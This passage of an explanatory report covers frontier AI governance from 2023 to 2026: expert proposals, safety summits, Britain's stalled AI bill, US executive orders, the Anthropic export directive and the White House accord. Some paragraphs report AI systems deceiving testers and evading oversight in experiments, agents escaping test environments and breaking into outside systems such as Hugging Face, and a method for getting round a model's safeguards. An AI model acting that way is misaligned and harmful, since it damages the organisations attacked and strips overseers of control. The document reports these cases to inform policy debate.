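The requests became stricter between October 2023 and May 2024. In the first draft, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that governments must be prepared to "pause development" of exceptionally capable systems if worrying capabilities appeared. The later 2023 version changed this to "halt their development and deployment". In both versions the measure lasts only until adequate protections are ready, though "halt" sounds more final than "pause". The addition of "deployment" matters more, because it would let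 a government withdraw a model that a company had already finished.

The first draft did not mention the burden of proof. The later version put the onus on companies to show that their plans kept risks below an acceptable level, and by publication this had become a demand for safety cases. In 2023 the researchers wanted companies to make if-then commitments, and in 2024 they wanted governments to write them into policy. The drafts had asked only for institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, and the published paper added a call for much better funding. The request for one-third of research budgets did not change. Trevor Darrell, a specialist in computer vision, joined the original 24 authors.

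### Criticism and replies

Critics focused on licensing. TIME reported in October 2023 that some AI developers and commentators thought it would favour large companies, which can more easily afford a licence. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", because only companies developing the largest and most capable models would need one. He was more worried that companies would influence the legislation and weaken it. Russell called the accusation that large companies wanted regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He said sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open every year.

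Bengio's reply holds for the many small firms that build products on other companies' models, since they would need no licence. It is weaker for a new company trying to build a frontier model, which would have to pay for a licence before it had any income. The burden depends on the price. If a licence cost $5 million and the model $300 million, the licence would add less than 2%, and the cost of computing would remain the larger obstacle. A slow or unpredictable regulator could harm a newcomer more than the fee would, because an established company can sell its existing models while it waits. Russell's comparison doesn't settle the matter, since a cafe doesn't need a safety case to open.

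TIME also judged that the recommendations "do not break new ground", because they closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Russell thought circumstances had changed, since governments now accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do. The paper was an answer, and for that purpose agreement among experts is more useful than originality.

One co-author commented online that the draft was valuable as the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do apart from pausing, written with "no participation from industry". That was not quite accurate, since co-author Pieter Abbeel was also president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement, were not co-authors, so the paper's requests are harder to dismiss as advertising for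 those companies' products. Abbeel, who had not signed the earlier letters, told TIME that he preferred the draft's cautiously optimistic tone.

### What the lead authors have asked for since

In September 2024 Bengio, Hinton and Yao joined another appeal, which Fortune (2024) covered. It proposed that governments, philanthropists and companies finance global AI safety and verification funds to pay for independent research into technical checks on AI. That autumn Brauner (2024), in *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems*, restated the *Science* paper's advice for policymakers in Britain.

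In 2025 Bengio and Hinton asked for more by signing the Future of Life Institute's statement on prohibiting superintelligence. Under the *Science* paper's scheme, a regulator could license an exceptionally capable system once its developer had adequate protections in place. The statement set conditions on scientific consensus and public support, which such a developer might still not meet. Both men also backed a call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer may cross.

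Russell was still asking for licensing in 2026. That year's International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites the *Science* paper but is meant to summarise the evidence for governments and recommends no particular policy.

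## The AI safety summits and the law Britain promised

The International AI Safety Report came out of a series of summits that Britain began in November 2023, five months after the extinction statement. At these summits, governments accepted in writing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and companies promised to keep the danger within limits, but nobody took on a legal duty. Britain later promised a binding law for the companies that build the most powerful models. By December 2026, its government had not introduced the bill, and a senior minister was arguing against one.

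### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government (2023) called it a "world-first agreement" and named the United States and China among the parties.

In the words Chambers quotes, the signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They accepted that such harm could be deliberate or unintentional, which covers both misuse and loss of control, although the text does not use the word "extinction". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not define catastrophic harm or say how much risk was too much. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop policies country by country, which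 left each government free to do very little. The declaration mattered mostly because both Washington and Beijing signed it, which made it harder for a government to dismiss the danger as the worry of a few researchers.

The next day, a smaller group that did not include China went further and backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as participants.

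The summit also had two lasting results, which ministers described in a written statement to the UK Parliament. One was a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The other was Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.

### What a safety institute does

AI safety institutes test frontier models but usually have no power to regulate. In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model. Specialists ask the model for help with dangerous tasks, such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a mock computer network, and measure how far it gets. They also try to get past its safeguards. The institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it anyway.

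Testing by the British institute gives ministers information that does not depend on the companies' own accounts. The companies get free expert testing, which gives them some reason to cooperate, but they did not always do so. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute that access. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that a House of Commons committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Publicity was the only penalty available, since no developer had broken a law.

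Other countries, including the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea, copied Britain's model and set up their own institutes. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of cooperating on this science. The institutes later formed a network, but the word "safety" fell out of favour. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on crime and national security. The Trump administration gave the American institute a new name and remit that June, and the network dropped "safety" from its name in December.

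### What companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in May 2024. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU pledged more cooperation, but the companies made the more specific promises. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to take these steps:

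1. Assess the severe risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the model's risks below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, do not develop or release the model at all.
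5. Make named people or bodies inside the company responsible for all this, and keep investing in the ability to do it.
6. Tell the public how the scheme works, apart from details that would increase the risk or expose sensitive commercial information.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not yet published such a safety framework were to do so before the next summit, in France.

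The fourth step is remarkable because competing companies publicly promised to abandon a product if they could not make it safe. The promise resembles the if-then commitments in the *Science* paper. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. A company that set its threshold very high could keep the promise without ever having to stop. A spokesperson for the British technology ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

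Most companies kept the promise to publish. By March 2025, a month after the French summit, the testing organisation METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen. The other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, had joined later, as had some others that officials added to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were not on METR's list.

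The frameworks' content was weaker. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so a good part of the shortfall did not come from unsolved science. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and nearly all failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise to stop there.

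In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul AI safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing its safety evaluations at the time. Google said it was honouring the commitments. They set no deadline for publishing a model's test results, and no one had the authority to rule on the complaint.

In a statement at Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also set a goal of developing proposals on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the French summit. China attended but did not sign the statement. Shared thresholds would have removed the main weakness of the companies' promises, which was that each company could choose its own limit.

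### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting of 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement dealt with wider access to AI, its effect on jobs, its energy use and the need for it to be "inclusive and sustainable", but set no thresholds for severe risk. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India.

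The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security.

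The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with much broader agreement. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its declaration. Everything in the declaration was voluntary, and secure and trustworthy AI was one of its seven themes, alongside subjects such as economic growth, science and skills. Leading companies also made new promises to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

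Although the United States signed, it still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Bengio told TIME that the United States had also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, after commenting on earlier drafts.

The number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to more than 80 at New Delhi partly because Britain had invited only a small group. The subject also mattered, because almost any government can support better access to AI, while an agreed limit on dangerous capabilities would restrain the few countries that have frontier developers.

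Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, a date that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, announced in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, will co-host, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) lists the participation of developing countries and closer links between standards, science and practical uses among Switzerland's priorities. Rösti also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries that promotes freedom online, so the absence of loss of control from his list may be a poor guide to the programme in Geneva.

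### What the scientific report found on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues published the 2026 report two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report has stayed closer to the original warnings than any other part of the summit process.

For people to lose control of an AI system, it must have the ability to evade or resist correction, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance, such as unsupervised access to computers and money. The evidence is best on ability, which Bengio and colleagues judged insufficient so far but improving. On tendency, researchers have seen models in laboratory experiments deceive their testers and try to get round oversight. But researchers often put the models in artificial situations, and sometimes told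 them to reach their goal whatever happened, so the experiments show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and the report does not settle the question. Some consider it implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention now, given how bad it would be.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a growing number of reports in autumn 2026 that agents from American laboratories were behaving unpredictably and attacking government computers in Australia, the United States and Canada. Because these incidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face, happened outside the laboratory, they weaken the objection that AI misbehaves only in contrived experiments. They do not show that a system could withstand a determined attempt to shut it down.

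### From "not to rush" to a manifesto promise

Six days before Bletchley, Sunak said Britain's answer to the risks was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His policy, set out in a March 2023 white paper, was to let existing regulators apply five general principles in their own fields. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in banks.

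Like the "precision regulation" IBM had asked for, this approach covered uses of AI but not a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. Sunak's ministers partly accepted the point in February 2024, when they wrote that every country would need legislation once people understood the risks better.

Parliament was not pushing hard for more at the time. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises a report from that same month in which peers said policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. They wanted the government to do more to help British companies and address more immediate risks, and warned that large developers might capture their regulators. In May a Commons committee also judged that working through existing regulators was the right approach, as Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about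 Artificial Intelligence* recorded.

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour instead promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it promised in the King's Speech, which sets out a British government's legislative programme, to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the following year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute independent of ministers.

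### Why the bill did not come

The government gave a new reason for delaying the bill at almost every stage. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put it off because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright. Musicians, writers and film-makers were then fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission. Adding copyright tied a short bill about a handful of companies to a bitter political dispute and delayed it by at least another year.

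In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the technology department that had been preparing the legislation. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) described peers' demands for a clear strategy. Two months later a government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

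At Labour's conference that autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave another reason for doing without a bill. Breese reports him saying that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

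The legal half of this claim does not hold up. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister was overstating the legal position. Copying protected work without a licence can be an infringement, but the owner normally has to sue, and a developer that buys licences or uses its own material may train any model it likes. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The claim also fails to address people's worries about superintelligence, because a rule that keeps developers from training models in Britain does not protect the British from a model built in California.

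### The pressure in Parliament

By then many parliamentarians wanted to go much further than ministers on regulating AI. In a Commons debate, Iqbal Mohamed MP said that relying on existing rules left a practical gap, because a regulator could audit a human adviser but had no equivalent way of enforcing rules against an automated one (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The House of Lords debated the risks of advanced AI in January 2026 and again on 4 June. In the June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer compared AI with nuclear technology and argued that governments' "regulatory squeamishness" was partly due to private companies controlling AI development. The peer thought the US government feared falling behind China and the British government feared holding back growth. The peer also listed people who were by then calling for action, including the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the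 head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic. The peer asked why the British government hesitated to legislate on AI safety when it was already legislating on cybersecurity.

In September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A British shutdown order could cut off a service or a data centre in Britain, but it could not by itself stop a model running on servers abroad. The same month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused" and urged immediate action, mainly over discrimination, privacy and redress. It worried that developers can pass legal responsibility to the businesses that use their products, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a fault.

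The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for a frontier law on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has MPs from three parties and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. It identified ten gaps, including no definition of unacceptable risk, no controls on models that a company uses only internally, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. Much of the list matches what Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked for in *Science* two and a half years earlier.

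The MPs also acknowledged that a British law would have limited reach. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Chinese developers increasingly release theirs as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A government can make a company withdraw a service, but it has no practical way to recall copies people have already downloaded.

### What the institute can compel

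AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and its findings are influential. In late 2026 it found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. But it is not a regulator, and it has no statutory power to demand access to a model. The business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A developer could lawfully release a model the day after receiving alarming test results from AISI.

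Even the government's access to unreleased models is uncertain. In a statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to them. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government would not have needed to do this work if it had a legal right to the models. Narayan also wrote that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology.

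He also said the government might add to a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords, and it tabled a new clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. She objected that the government had introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with about one day for scrutiny.

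If Smith is right, the clause would indirectly give Britain its first binding control over frontier developers. The law would cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. That would address some of the cyber danger. It would not cover a model that the developer had not yet supplied to any essential service, or much of the risk from pathogens or from AI that speeds up its own development.

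### The argument of December 2026

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said that Britain might lose access to the leading models if it imposed such a duty and that no country could pass such a law alone, and added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had said that testing before release should become the norm.

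Reynolds had a serious point about bargaining power. Britain has no frontier developer of its own and needs foreign models for business and for defence against cyberattacks. According to the Guardian, officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access if Britain created a new regulator, since companies may show less to a country that can punish them for what it finds. Byrne answered that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever a company builds it. Governments already set terms for imported cars and medicines in this way.

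Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites to support her worries about regulation, gives some idea of how much regulation limits access to models. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, which has binding rules. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, and the European rules can explain only part of the 11%. The difference of four percentage points is a real loss of access, but the EU is far from being cut off. The comparison may make Byrne's case look stronger than it is, though, because a company that abandoned Britain would lose many fewer customers than one that abandoned the EU. Still, a duty to submit models for testing would change little for companies that already submit them voluntarily, and would mainly affect a company that wanted to refuse.

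Instead of a national law, Burnham has proposed a "global code" for AI, to follow Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The business committee has begun collecting evidence for a more ambitious plan, an international convention on AI safety in the same year. Either plan would need the agreement of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

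## The United States government: from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 accord

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government, unlike Britain's, can regulate them directly. Since 2023 two presidents have collected promises from these companies and issued executive orders about frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and used export law against two models already in use. Congress has held hearings and drafted bills, but by early December 2026 it had passed no general statute on frontier models.

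### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

The main promise was to "red-team" new models before release, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Company staff and outside experts would test whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack computer systems or copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, publish what each model could and could not do, and protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Other promises covered marks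 for AI-generated content and research into bias and privacy.

Self-copying was on the list because it is one way people could lose control of a system. But the testing promise covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the companies had not promised to hold back a model if they found a danger. The Seoul commitments of 2024 added that promise. The companies said they would keep their promises until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so they expected a law to follow.

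### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made part of this a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards defence. The Act also lets the government demand information about companies' capacity to supply defence needs. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

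The order told the Commerce Department to use this power on any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". That meant a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, or by evading human control through deception. Such a company had to report:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from interference;
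- who owned and held the weights, and how it guarded them against theft;
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done about the dangers they revealed.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of that threshold. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would not have covered them.

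The order also dealt with foreigners who rent American computers over the internet. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) shows that cloud companies would have to report a foreign customer's training run if it passed 10^26 operations and used a cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. These two numbers fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

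In practice, training might run at 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a cluster exactly at the limit would take about a month to reach the threshold. A customer willing to wait two months could have used a cluster half as fast and stayed outside the rule, at least until Commerce changed the definition. Commerce proposed detailed regulations for both kinds of report in 2024 but finalised neither before Biden left office.

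### What Biden could not order

A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers that Congress has given them, but only Congress can create new powers. Biden therefore could not use his 2023 executive order to set up the licensing agency that Sam Altman had described to senators, make developers liable for damage, or fine a company for releasing a dangerous model. If a company's tests showed that its model helped novices grow a virus, the company could comply with the order by reporting the results and still release the model.

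Some parts of the order used the government's money instead. Agencies that pay for biology research were to require the laboratories they funded to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, which involved checking whether customers had requested sequences from a dangerous pathogen. Screening could stop an attacker who had already got past a model's safeguards, although a privately funded laboratory could buy its DNA from other suppliers. The order asked the Department of Homeland Security only to recommend how to regulate AI models that might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

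Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Biden was stretching a law about defence supplies to cover software. Trump promised during his campaign to repeal the order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress, and the reporting duties ended with the order. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order.

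In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Despite the new name, the center kept testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and by June 2026 it had expanded those agreements.

### Thirty days' notice, if the company agrees

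By spring 2026 AI models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, and the White House wanted early access to the most capable ones. Trump was about to sign an order on this in May but called off the ceremony. He was concerned that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law-firm briefing *New AI Executive Order*, by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), reports that technology leaders had already assembled at the White House when he withdrew the order. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

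*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else, and the developer and the government would choose "trusted partners" to receive it next. A bank or electricity company chosen as a partner would have time to find and repair its weaknesses before criminals could use the model to look for them.

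The trigger is a measured capability, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had called for in *Science*, not an amount of compute. But because the test is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the limit is sensible. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that posed no hacking risk but could greatly help someone grow a pathogen would not qualify.

Participation is voluntary. Cooper and colleagues note that companies can choose when and how to take part, but one that refuses could face criticism if its model later causes harm. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. That wording did not stop the government from demanding a licence under another law, which it did ten days later.

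### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

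Export law could apply to people inside the country because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France. Commerce can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

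Lutnick's letter cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American goods from military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found both uses novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export, and Anthropic's customers use its models remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The regulation is also a weak basis for excluding all foreigners, because it concerns only a few hostile countries.

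The government still had an argument for banning all foreign access. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks. If a model can write such software, its answers may be controlled technology. He concluded in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that such a ban might then be justified, but only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.

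David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the method made Fable usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow method that revealed a handful of minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government did not publish the letter or its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. Some suspected the government of holding a grudge, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" that year after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

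An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

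Anthropic made promises at the same time, perhaps in return. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company agreed to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of ways around a model's safeguards. OpenAI had also limited its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

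After June, companies had seen what might happen if they refused a government request. The voluntary scheme now carried something close to a penalty, though no law specified when the government would impose it. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write proper standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for much the same thing days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

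For people worried about extinction, the June directive was evidence that the US government can make a company withdraw a frontier model within hours, but it did much less to reduce the danger. It kept foreigners from using two models but left Anthropic's American staff free to use them and to train more capable ones. Once the company had found a way to check nationality, the directive did nothing to stop an American from misusing the two models.

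### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June officials worried that hostile people might get hold of a capable model, but no hostile person was involved when OpenAI's unsupervised agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

Other companies had similar trouble. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model had gone beyond its intended limits. Developers have to let a model attempt real hacking techniques to measure its ability, so a safety test can become a real attack if the model gets out of the test environment.

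Neither of the June measures would have done much about this. The 30-day review comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but a model can break out earlier, while the developer is still testing it. A licence for foreign users is irrelevant when the only user is the developer. Trump's June order also directed prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main US hacking statute punishes someone who intentionally enters a system without authorisation. If an agent chose the target and nobody at the company wanted it to, prosecutors would struggle to show that intent.

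OpenAI may have had warning. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The *Science* paper proposed a duty to report concerns or near misses to a regulator, which is meant for situations like this. Until January 2025 the federal government required developers to report their red-team results, but not incidents as such.

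### Trump, Johnson and the "hoax"

In September people in the AI industry again warned publicly that the technology could wipe out humanity, and this time the leaders of the US government answered them directly. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the fears were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters on 15 September, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

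Trump was partly right about his powers, as Anthropic had discovered in June. But export licences are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and criminal law mostly applies after somebody has done damage, so it is useless against a catastrophe that nobody survives. Neither helps much against a catastrophe that a company causes by accident.

Johnson's advice had a problem that the Future of Life Institute had described in 2023: a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. He also objected to a moratorium, but most of the bills then before Congress did not propose one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks that covered catastrophic risk. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Another bipartisan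 bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have required a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he thought the industry should write its own rules first and Congress could later make some of them law. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to "firm it up". But John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect any AI measure to reach a vote in that session, and several senators told Roll Call that their party's weekly policy lunch had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

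### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House, where Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to models that hack other systems.
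2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that repairs happen.

Banks organise their risk management in a similar way. The business manages its own risks, a separate department checks it, and auditors check both. But a bank also has a government supervisor who can fine it or restrict its business if the arrangement fails. The accord has no supervisor and no penalties. A company picks its own auditor, who reports to the board, and the findings don't have to be shared with the public or the government. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

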